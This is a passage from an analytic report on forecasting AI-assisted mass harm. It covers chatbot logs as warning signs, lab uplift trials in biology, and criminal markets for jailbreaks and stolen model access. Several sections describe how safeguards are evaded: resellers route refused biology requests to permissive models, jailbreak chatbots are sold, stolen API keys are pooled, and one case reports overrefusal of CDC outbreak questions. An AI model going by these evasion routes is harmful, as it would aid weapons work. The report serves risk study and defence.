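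How rare a warning sign is among harmless people matters far more than how common it is among attackers. Raising the share of attackers who show the sign from 50% to 100% would only halve the number of false alarms for each true one. Finding a sign that appears in one harmless person in a million, instead of one in a thousand, would cut that number from 2,000 to two. Sarin residue outside a building is a sign of this kind, but hateful posts are too common among harmless people.

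### Chat logs as a new kind of leakage

Leakage means telling a third party, so a conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit the definition neatly. Most leakers in the shooting study told a person they knew, but someone who asks a chatbot how to prepare an attack may assume that nobody else will read the exchange. Other users confide in chatbots as they would in a friend, so some logs will contain leakage in the ordinary sense.

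Logs may be more useful as evidence of pathway behaviour, the research and planning that a secretive attacker hides from everyone. Bowers did much of his planning on the internet, and no one noticed. If a similar attacker used a commercial chatbot to choose a target, the chatbot's developer would hold a record of the plan while there was still time to act. Some attackers in the plots that ICCT collected did consult chatbots. But a conversation gives no warning if police find it only after an arrest. An attacker as careful as Bowers might also avoid commercial services, so logs, like other signs, would mostly expose careless attackers.

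The broader a warning sign is, the more harmless people a developer would have to investigate to find attackers in time. Suppose a service has 500 million users and, at a generous estimate, one in a million is an attacker. A sign that appears in half of attackers would identify 250 of the 500. If 0.1% of other users showed it too, the developer would also flag about 500,000 harmless people. Reviewing their conversations for ten minutes each would take around 83,000 hours, or the work of about 40 full-time staff for a year. A large company could afford that. The greater harm would be to users' privacy, because strangers would read the private conversations of half a million people, including novelists, students, victims of violence, and people frightened by their own thoughts.

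Passing all those names to the police would be far worse. Investigators could not look into half a million people properly, and a few would become suspects because they seemed to fit. That happened to Kono, a victim's husband who had called for help, even though a crime had certainly been committed and there were few candidates. Suspecting him also gave the real attackers more time.

A narrower rule, under which a developer escalates only when a user persistently seeks practical help with attacking an identified target, would be easier to defend. If one harmless user in a million did this, the service would flag about 500 harmless people alongside the 250 attackers, although far fewer than half of attackers might be this explicit. Nobody has published the rates needed to tell whether a rule can be this precise.

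If Peterson and colleagues are right that many leakers want help, a developer that reported every violent remark to the police would teach troubled people to stop making them, and would lose the warning and the chance to help. Offering crisis support in response to a vague remark does little harm, even if the person poses no threat. Reporting to the police makes sense when a conversation contains a target and a plan.

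## Judging whether cyber misuse trends carry over to biological and chemical misuse

Chat logs may expose an individual attacker, but forecasters also want to know whether trends across many users can warn of a large attack. The clearest trend in AI misuse is in hacking. In about two years, attackers went from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents carry out most of a break-in. This trend is an early warning of much deadlier attacks only if biological and chemical misuse later follows the same course.

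### What a leading indicator needs

A good leading indicator changes before its target and moves with it, and the two share a cause that makes the pattern likely to last. Building permits are a good leading indicator of construction because builders apply for them first, a fall in permits usually comes before a fall in building, and demand for houses drives both.

AI-assisted hacking seems to have come first, because AI agents already run intrusions and nobody has recorded an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack above the mass-harm threshold. This order is weak evidence that biological or chemical attacks will follow, since hacking would also come first if they never happened. Demand for help with hacking may not have come first. ChatGPT users were asking about poisons and pathogens in the summer of 2025, at about the time a criminal was using a coding agent to extort 17 organisations.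 Since then, AI-assisted hacking has got further than biological or chemical misuse.

Nobody can check whether AI-assisted hacking rises and falls with AI-assisted mass-casualty biological attacks, because no such attacks have occurred. The nearest substitute is to measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, novices who had the best available models in a real laboratory did no better overall than novices who had only the internet. At that point, at least, AI-assisted hacking and AI's help with biology were not moving together.

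The case for a common cause is much stronger.

### What hacking and biology have in common

Hackers and biologists use the same general-purpose models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that the link between the two fields is becoming more direct. Coding agents can now do by themselves some of the work involved in operating specialised biological design software, so more people can use it. Agents also let experts test many more designs and can help remove the safeguards from biological models.

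Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's outputs can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when those outputs contain little about either subject. The stronger model's safeguards do not transfer with these abilities.

Hackers and biologists also get around access controls in similar ways, through resellers, proxy servers and false identities. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the operator of a banned service returned within days. Measuring how quickly banned users return would therefore be informative about both fields.

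Still, an indicator can be redundant when it shares a common cause with the event being forecast. Suppose that a biological attack has a 1% chance in a given year if models are weak and 3% if they are strong, and that a surge in hacking has a 20% chance if models are weak and 90% if they are strong. A forecaster who thinks weak and strong models equally likely puts the chance of an attack at 2%. After a surge, the odds are 4.5 to one that models are strong, and the forecast rises to about 2.6%. But a forecaster who has already tested the models and knows that they are strong stays at 3% after a surge, because the surge is connected to the attack only through the strength of the models.

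Developers and governments test the models directly, so the hacking record is most useful for what tests can't measure, such as how fast criminals adopt a new ability. The method of the Chinese campaign GTG-1002, which Anthropic documented in November 2025, had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. If models became able to supply whatever a biological project lacks, defenders should not count on having years before that ability spread. Ten months is probably near the fast end of the range, though, because hackers can try out a new tool the day they get it.

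### Why a laboratory is slower than a network

The three kinds of attack differ most in what an attempt costs and how soon the attacker learns whether it worked.

| | Hacking | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to learn whether a step worked | Seconds to hours | Often days or weeks | Usually shorter than in biology |
| Materials | A computer and a connection | Living material and a working laboratory | Toxic substances or their ingredients, many of which governments control |
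| Hands-on skill | Very little | A great deal | Less than in biology, but still considerable |
| Danger to the person trying | Arrest | Infection and arrest | Poisoning and arrest |
| Attacks before AI | Constant | Very few, mostly small | Few, including one with thousands of casualties |
| Evidence of help from AI | Agents carry out whole intrusions | Large gains on written tests, little in the laboratory | Requests for recipes, but no comparable laboratory trial |

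Slow feedback matters because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working. A hacker who makes one attempt an hour, 40 hours a week, makes 320 in eight weeks and is almost certain to succeed at least once. Someone who needs a week for each attempt makes eight in that time and has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once.

By the same arithmetic, if better advice doubled the chance of success per attempt to 4%, the hacker would gain almost nothing, having been nearly certain to succeed already, but the laboratory worker's overall chance would rise from 15% to 28%. Good advice helps most when people can make only a few attempts, so slow feedback protects against biological misuse only while the advice is poor.

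Motives also differ. Thieves can sell stolen data within days, and governments want the secrets their spies steal. Hardly anyone profits from releasing a disease, and the person who releases it may catch it. Making hacking easier therefore attracts many more hackers, whereas making biological attacks easier would probably attract few new attackers, because so few people want the result. This difference is the strongest support for the separate-actors position, though states have an interest in both fields.

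### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the main published evidence of what people actually do. It describes five cases of users whose work could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and research details.

| Subject | User | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Virologists with civilian and military ties, using a reseller's platform | Later helped to edit research write-ups | Blocked all the exchanges about the original grant application |
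| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher outside the United States | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the work to weak models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | One customer of a reseller with more than a dozen | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, partly because its stated focus was weakening the virus |
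| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Let the work through largely unimpeded |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with the research and progress reports, keeping some descriptions deliberately vague | Let the work through largely unimpeded |

All five cases are dual-use research, which can serve medicine or weapons. The venom project, for example, aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and that it does "not assert that they intended harm". It considers the cases evidence that state actors of concern are running significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls to get help, not a sign of imminent biological threats.

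None of the five is a known misuse incident, because nobody has established an intent to cause harm. A forecaster who added them to a count of biological misuse would be counting suspected cases. The most concerning detail is that the work in the first application was to take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that civilians were doing it.

Even a complete log of a scientist's conversations with an AI model may not reveal that a programme is hostile, because the scientist may not know it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The warning signs in these cases came from context, such as a false location, a hidden identity and the institution that would do the work.

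Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This review is more useful than five selected cases because it covers a set period and a defined group of users. But it can't show a trend without a count of the dangerous projects among the 35 and a second sweep for comparison. Scientists at such institutions would use AI for research whether or not their governments wanted weapons, so the group's AI use as a whole is little evidence of a weapons program (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

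The cases help explain why the record contains so few biological incidents. Anthropic blocks biological requests more strictly than most other requests, and its strongest public models have the tightest restrictions. In the bird flu case, this left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that most of the help they gave was clerical. Either low demand or effective blocking would produce a short list of cases, and a forecaster needs to know which did.

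An AI company's count of blocked requests can be a misleading measure of demand, as the reseller's platform in the first case shows. The platform's developer described the academics as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals and changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. One of its software tests would fail if a request that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Suppose that researchers send 1,000 such requests a month and Claude blocks them all. If demand then doubles but 80% of requests go to other models, Anthropic will record 400 blocked requests, a 60% drop.

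Developers could correct for part of this by pooling their records, and Anthropic did share its findings with other affected AI companies.

### Requests to ChatGPT

The scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and belonged to institutions. The other large set of observed users seems much more mixed. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, and OpenAI said that most of the requests concerned poisons.

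Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought high-school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. The guides are weaker evidence than they sound, because employees could judge how easy they were to read but couldn't tell whether they worked without following them.

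"Hundreds" is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, since even 900 people on a service with 500 million would be fewer than two in a million. The count also includes only users OpenAI noticed, and it mixes curiosity, fiction, bravado and real intent. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the report, describes one user who obtained instructions for a highly toxic substance and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. That conversation is much stronger evidence of intent to harm than a question about how a historical poison worked, though the user wanted to kill family members, not carry out a mass attack.

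OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. According to Digi.no, American law did not directly require it to. As a result, probably nobody knows what became of most of the account holders. A forecaster would learn much more from checking how many of a few dozen of them had bought materials or threatened someone than from a larger count of such users.

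The report is stronger evidence that safeguards sometimes fail. Scientists who tested leading chatbots also obtained weapons-related answers, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Tighter filters would also have drawbacks. Digi.no reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace an outbreak on a cruise ship because it refused questions containing the word "pathogen". In ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun objects that companies are making such value judgements for society without democratic oversight.

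### The Active Site trial

Requests to AI models show what people want to do, and a controlled trial can show whether the answers help them do it. The best such trial comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological subjects. The researchers randomly gave participants either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

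For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is harmless to people. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 participants in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). But AI had helped with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

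The AI group lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in seeing how a skilled person moves. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

The result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. Because so few people finished, the researchers estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would therefore find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if AI did nothing, which is a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of no effect. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the ratio in favour of no effect over a tripling is about 3.5. Pooling all the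 tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they could not study at home or ask a friend. A determined group would have more than 156 hours and could recruit someone who already had the skills.

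### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Better models would help novices little if the novices failed because they lacked hands-on practice, but the result could change quickly if they failed because the models misled them.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the AI group's records with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND. They looked at a DNA assembly task in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way of joining them before touching any equipment. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded at the task, which suggested that the rest had failed because of poor manual technique.

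Laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% instead of 21%.

If all 60 participants who ordered materials had had a workable plan and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. This estimate is generous, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, wrong advice could account for a large part of the failures on this task. The original results are consistent with this, because it was the only task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group.

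Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, add that routine manual skills take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. But learning single skills in weeks didn't enable many people to complete the sequence, and a real project would have more steps than the trial.

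### Written tests and laboratory results

Written tests of the same generation of models gave far more alarming results. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people behind the Active Site trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

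Both studies gave novices access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. One found a fourfold gain on paper, and the other, a laboratory trial, found no significant gain in completing the sequence of lab work. The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a novice could carry out a biological attack, because it includes the stages at which most novices fail. Neither kind of study can yet be checked against actual misuse, because there is no known AI-assisted biological attack.

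Experts' forecasts were wrong in the same way as the written tests. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists overestimated most, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

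Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would put the chance at 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only roughly double the danger. That seems reasonable, because the outbreak forecast includes accidents by professionals, and an attacker also needs the desire to kill, the materials and a means of release.

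Written tests are still useful. They can be run within days of a new model's release, so their results can show when another laboratory trial is due. They are also more informative about people who already have the skills, because a trained virologist can recognise a wrong answer, knows how to handle cells, and has a laboratory. The best controlled evidence concerns novices, while the best observed evidence concerns professionals. The users in Anthropic's five cases were scientists, so a trial with novices provides little evidence of how much AI helps them.

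### Newer models

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. Evidence about 2026 models is mixed, and most of it comes from planning exercises.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on designing a common kind of DNA experiment in full. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a complete procedure. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of 50 (72%). Ten independent attempts at 27% would have solved about 96%, so the model keeps failing at the same tasks. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the work could see the mistakes. A novice with ten plans would therefore have trouble picking out a good one.

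*ABC-Bench* (2026) suggests, however, that the hands-on barrier could weaken. In a laboratory test, a model wrote the instructions for a robot that joins pieces of DNA, correcting errors in its code after seeing the error messages, and all three runs worked. This was a small number of runs of a routine procedure, on equipment that most people don't own. Still, the robot did the handling that a novice would otherwise have to learn. The barrier would matter less if such machines became cheap and common, or if companies ran them for customers without checking the work.

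Developers have begun to run their own studies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test in which novices had five hours to write a plan, without laboratory work, using either Reflection's model or a rival, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. Until someone repeats the Active Site trial with current models, a forecaster should treat its result as a lower bound on what AI can add. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they made these predictions before the reanalysis of the trial's failures appeared.

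### Chemical weapons

Chemical misuse needs a separate judgement from biological misuse, because past attackers, including Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State, have done more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, and because the studies of AI mostly don't cover chemistry. A chemical agent does not have to be kept alive or made to spread from person to person, which avoids some of the hardest problems in biology. But it can't multiply after release, which limits the harm.

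Chemical attacks are easier to carry out than biological ones, but their worst outcomes are less severe. That ease matters more when forecasting attacks above the mass-harm line, because a chemical attack can cross that line without coming close to the worst biological outcomes. Biological attacks matter far more when forecasting events that kill 100,000 people.

Small and large events are also more closely connected in chemistry. People have long used poison to kill one victim, and some have gone on to kill several, so there are more intermediate cases between an ordinary murder and a mass attack than in biology, which has few. The continuity position is therefore stronger for chemical misuse, and a count of small poisonings might give a forecaster some information about large ones. Going from one victim to dozens is still a big step, because it takes larger quantities and a way to reach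 many people at once, neither of which a household poisoner needs or a chatbot's recipe has to include.

The evidence about AI and chemistry consists mainly of OpenAI's statement that most of the requests in the Wall Street Journal's report concerned poisons. This is evidence of demand but not of uplift, because instructions for making some poisons were in print long before chatbots, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. The Active Site result can't be used to estimate uplift in chemistry, since keeping cells alive for weeks is a different skill. A comparable chemistry trial with harmless substances would be possible and would take less time.

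Chemical projects also leave evidence that hacking does not, such as the ingredient purchases that investigators traced to Aum. Suppliers' reports of unusual orders are therefore likely to predict a chemical attack better than any trend in computer crime. The most informative AI incident would be one in which someone used a chatbot to make a poison that injured several people, because it would involve the mechanism of a larger attack, which AI-run break-ins do not, however many occur.

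## Following criminal tool markets and the trade in model access

Many criminals who use AI get their tools or accounts from other criminals, on forums and marketplaces that researchers and police also read. These markets could give people who want to kill the AI capabilities that thieves use. They also provide data on prices, customer numbers and complaints, which AI developers' records of misuse mostly lack.

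### The criminal chatbots of 2023

In the summer of 2023, sellers began advertising chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which they said would write malware and deceptive emails without refusing. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of such services, *Malla*. They searched 13,353 listings on nine criminal marketplaces and forums and found 14 services, the most expensive at $199 a month. They also found 198 free equivalents on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

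The services whose workings Lin and colleagues could identify ran on OpenAI's models or on freely available models without safeguards. In many cases the product was essentially a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The researchers collected 182 jailbreaks. By March 2024 only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked, and three of the others had stopped working because OpenAI retired the models they ran on.

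Buyers often got little or nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service, but none of the sellers delivered. They asked the nine services they did obtain for programs to exploit two known software flaws. Of the 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. A higher price did not mean better quality. Malicious code from a $120-a-month service compiled 22% of the time, compared with 57% for a $10 one. In a test, 83 people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of those that criminals had written without AI.

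The survey's best-known figure, WormGPT's income of $28,325 in about two months, is probably wrong. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments totaling 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, and valued the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542. That implies about $111,000 per bitcoin, but a bitcoin cost less than $32,000 that summer. Both dollar figures are close to the price of a single coin at the time, so the researchers seem to have forgotten to multiply the price by the number of coins. At that summer's prices, the payments were worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000, or $120 to $140 each, which fits WormGPT's advertised price of €109 a month. WormGPT's operators then closed it, blaming pressure from the media.

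### From chatbots to stolen access

Criminals still sell general-purpose chatbots relabelled as "unrestricted" hacking AI, charging $60 to $700, according to a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported the study in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). Leaked code from one service showed more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid. Paying users got an open model, made by the French company Mistral, that summarised public articles on cybersecurity. The more alarming advertised features did not exist.

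By 2025 some sellers were offering finished programs, a better product than the chatbot subscriptions of 2023. The ransomware seller with basic skills whom Anthropic described that August was based in the United Kingdom and had advertised since January. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with a control console cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. Anthropic does not say how many people bought it. The seller had many competitors. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), a report by the EU's police agency, Europol, records more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

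In 2026 the trade shifted towards access to the leading commercial models. Thieves collect API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and charge the cost to its account. Owners leave many of these keys in public code, apps and websites by mistake. According to Anthropic, the thieves often sell the keys through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who pool them and replace each one as it runs out. A stolen key lets its holder use a model for free and makes the activity look like a legitimate customer's. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran that campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

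Google's analysts found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI selling at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the first account. Some criminal and state-backed groups instead break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

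Other components are free. Security professionals publish attack frameworks for testing their clients' defences, and attackers combine these with free models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says one called Artex is getting the most attention. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that Artex was reportedly used to attack the European Commission. In a post quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the agency says attacks of this kind have taken some services offline and given intruders a foothold in some systems.

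By the Russian study's estimate, open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. If that holds, a hacking ability that appeared in a closed model in December 2026 would be available in open models, without monitoring or account bans, between May 2027 and January 2028.

### How a market could build capacity

The main reason to expect larger attacks from this trade is specialisation, which lets a weak attacker buy the parts they are missing. In the chain model, an attacker who completes each of ten steps half of the time succeeds 0.1% of the time overall. If specialists supply three of the steps and each purchase works 95% of the time, the attack succeeds 0.67% of the time, about seven times as often.

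One supplier can support many kinds of crime without sharing its customers' aims. In October 2025 police in Europe arrested seven Latvian nationals who rented out phone numbers from 40,000 SIM cards. Europol reports that customers used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts and went on to commit fraud, extortion and migrant smuggling, and to distribute child sexual abuse material.

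AI resellers also serve different kinds of customers. Resellers in China supplied the fake dating-app studio as well as companies that wanted to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The platform that served virologists relied on resellers too. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a commercial service already had a way around a developer's bans, a violent group would not need to find its own.

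Jailbreaking know-how also spreads beyond paying customers. ICCT cites research showing that terrorist actors exchange jailbreaking tips. This free exchange probably matters more for violence than the paid trade, because extremists share a cause and have little reason to charge each other. Europol adds that fraud networks often rely on jailbroken public models, so criminals also have a reason to keep finding new ways past safeguards.

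Profits could pay for better tools, though the chatbot sellers seem to earn too little. Two hundred customers who each paid $60 to $700 once would bring in $12,000 to $140,000, which might pay for a server and some advertising but not for training a powerful model. Thieves who sell data have more to invest. The Russian-speaking criminal who demanded up to $2.5 million from one victim later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. If one had succeeded, the criminal might have sold access to the restricted model to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

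### Why the trade may lead nowhere worse

According to the separate-actors position, people who commit crime for profit have good reasons to avoid mass killing, and their suppliers seem to fear attention too. In May 2021, criminals using ransomware from the DarkSide group caused the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not create problems for society, and within days the administrators of several Russian-language forums banned ransomware advertisements. One of the forums was XSS, where Lin and colleagues later found criminal AI services for sale. The case supports the idea that sellers fear attention, but it also shows that criminals seeking profit can cause a national emergency without intending to.

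Cheating by sellers is a second obstacle, and it continued after the chatbots of 2023. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

If half of all sellers cheat, a purchase that would otherwise work 95% of the time works only 47.5% of the time, so the weak attacker in the ten-step example would do slightly better without buying anything. But a buyer who loses $60 can try another seller, and forum reviews help buyers find an honest one, so cheating mostly delays patient buyers rather than stopping them. Honest sellers can also set themselves apart from cheats by guaranteeing free replacement of banned accounts.

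Tools that do work may still need a skilled user. *Dark AI*, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, found that most of the AI attack kits on forums were based on open-source testing platforms, and that an attack was likely to break down if the user could not interpret the output. Google has reported a system that ran whole intrusions with nobody involved, so BI.ZONE's conclusion that even the most advanced models could not carry out an attack autonomously is out of date. Its finding about unskilled users may still hold, because whoever built the system Google reported was probably skilled.

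Police pressure is another obstacle. In June 2025, European police closed Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace with more than 600,000 users, and arrested its administrator. Two other large markets then shut down, including Abacus, where Lin and colleagues had found AI services. Europol says that markets now close sooner, that administrators often vanish with their users' money, and that distrust between buyers and sellers is widespread.

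Specialisation makes this risk worse for the buyer, because each part comes from a different stranger who may be an informer. If each purchase carries a 5% chance of exposure, three purchases carry a 14% chance and ten carry a 40% chance. A thief might accept those odds for a large enough payoff. Someone planning a single mass attack has more to lose from early exposure, and does not need ten suppliers if a free model can do most of the work.

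### What attackers have bought before

Terrorists have bought weapons and explosives from ordinary criminals. The bombers who killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004 used explosives stolen from a mine, which they got largely in exchange for hashish. Both the supplier and the middleman who introduced him to the bombers had been police informers, so having informers in a market doesn't guarantee a warning. In Munich in 2016, a gunman killed nine people with a pistol he had bought on the dark web. Police caught the dealer by posing as customers, but only after the shooting.

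In both cases the attackers bought ordinary weapons, which the seller already had for other customers. No terrorist group is known to have bought a working chemical or biological weapon from criminals, and Aum Shinrikyo had to make its own. Criminal markets sell what many customers want, and hardly anyone else wants the missing part of a biological attack. The specialisation argument is therefore weak for deaths on a very large scale. It is much stronger for financial damage, because these markets sell ransomware, stolen logins and access to hacked networks.

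States are also customers. Europol uses the term "hybrid threat actors" for those who combine hacking with other hostile activity short of war, and says they increasingly use criminal networks for intrusions, ransomware and floods of traffic that knock websites offline. Europol writes that the criminals see such an actor as "simply another customer". It gives no count of these purchases, and it describes disruption, not mass killing. Still, a state that buys from criminals may worry less than they do about attracting police.

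Europol also describes The Com, a network of online extortion communities, as mixing hacking and child sexual exploitation with murder and violent extremism. This is some evidence against the separate-actors position, though the harm Europol describes is to individual victims.

Criminal hacking tools have been reused in more serious attacks at least twice. In 2007, criminals could buy BlackEnergy, a kit for flooding websites with traffic, on Russian-language forums. A much-altered version was inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. The 2017 NotPetya attack reused parts of Petya, ransomware that criminals had rented out the year before. The White House estimated that NotPetya had cost $10 billion.

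Both attacks also needed things that were not for sale. In Ukraine, the intruders spent months learning how the grid operators worked and then switched off the power by remote control. NotPetya spread with the help of a leaked American intelligence tool and a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. In each case, a state with the patience and intent to attack used a component that criminals had supplied. These two cases are also famous exceptions, since nearly all of the thousands of criminal tools were never used in a more serious attack.

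With AI, the best-documented transfer has been from the Chinese state campaign GTG-1002 to criminals and hacktivists, rather than from criminals to states. A criminal market is therefore a poor early warning of what a capable state will do, but a better guide to when weaker groups will be able to do what states already can.

### Signals to record

An analyst could keep a monthly record of four things, using the same venues and the same questions each time.

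| Signal | Position in 2026 | Change that would matter | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Discounts of up to 97% on commercial models | Buyers stop paying for stolen access although it still works | Open models are now good enough, so account bans protect less |
| Reliability | About 200 of one service's 4,000 users paid, for a relabelled open model | More repeat customers, fewer complaints and guarantees that sellers honour | Weak attackers can now depend on bought parts |
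| Who buys | Fraudsters, hackers, companies and state-linked groups | Repeat buyers with no visible way of making money from the purchase | Buyers want damage or secrets more than profit |
| What sellers refuse | Administrators ban goods that attract police | Sellers openly accept customers who want to kill | Fear of attention no longer restrains them |

Prices are the easiest market data to collect, but also the easiest to misread. A fall in the price of stolen keys can mean that thieves have more to sell or that fewer people want them, so an analyst also needs some measure of sales. The price of a working jailbreak is a rough guide to the strength of safeguards, because it should rise as jailbreaks become harder to find. Discounts are weak evidence about mass harm, because a group planning a huge attack can afford $200 a month at full price and would value a guarantee that its access will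 survive a ban more than a discount. A credible offer of access to a model that its developer restricts would be more worrying than any change in the price of ordinary accounts.

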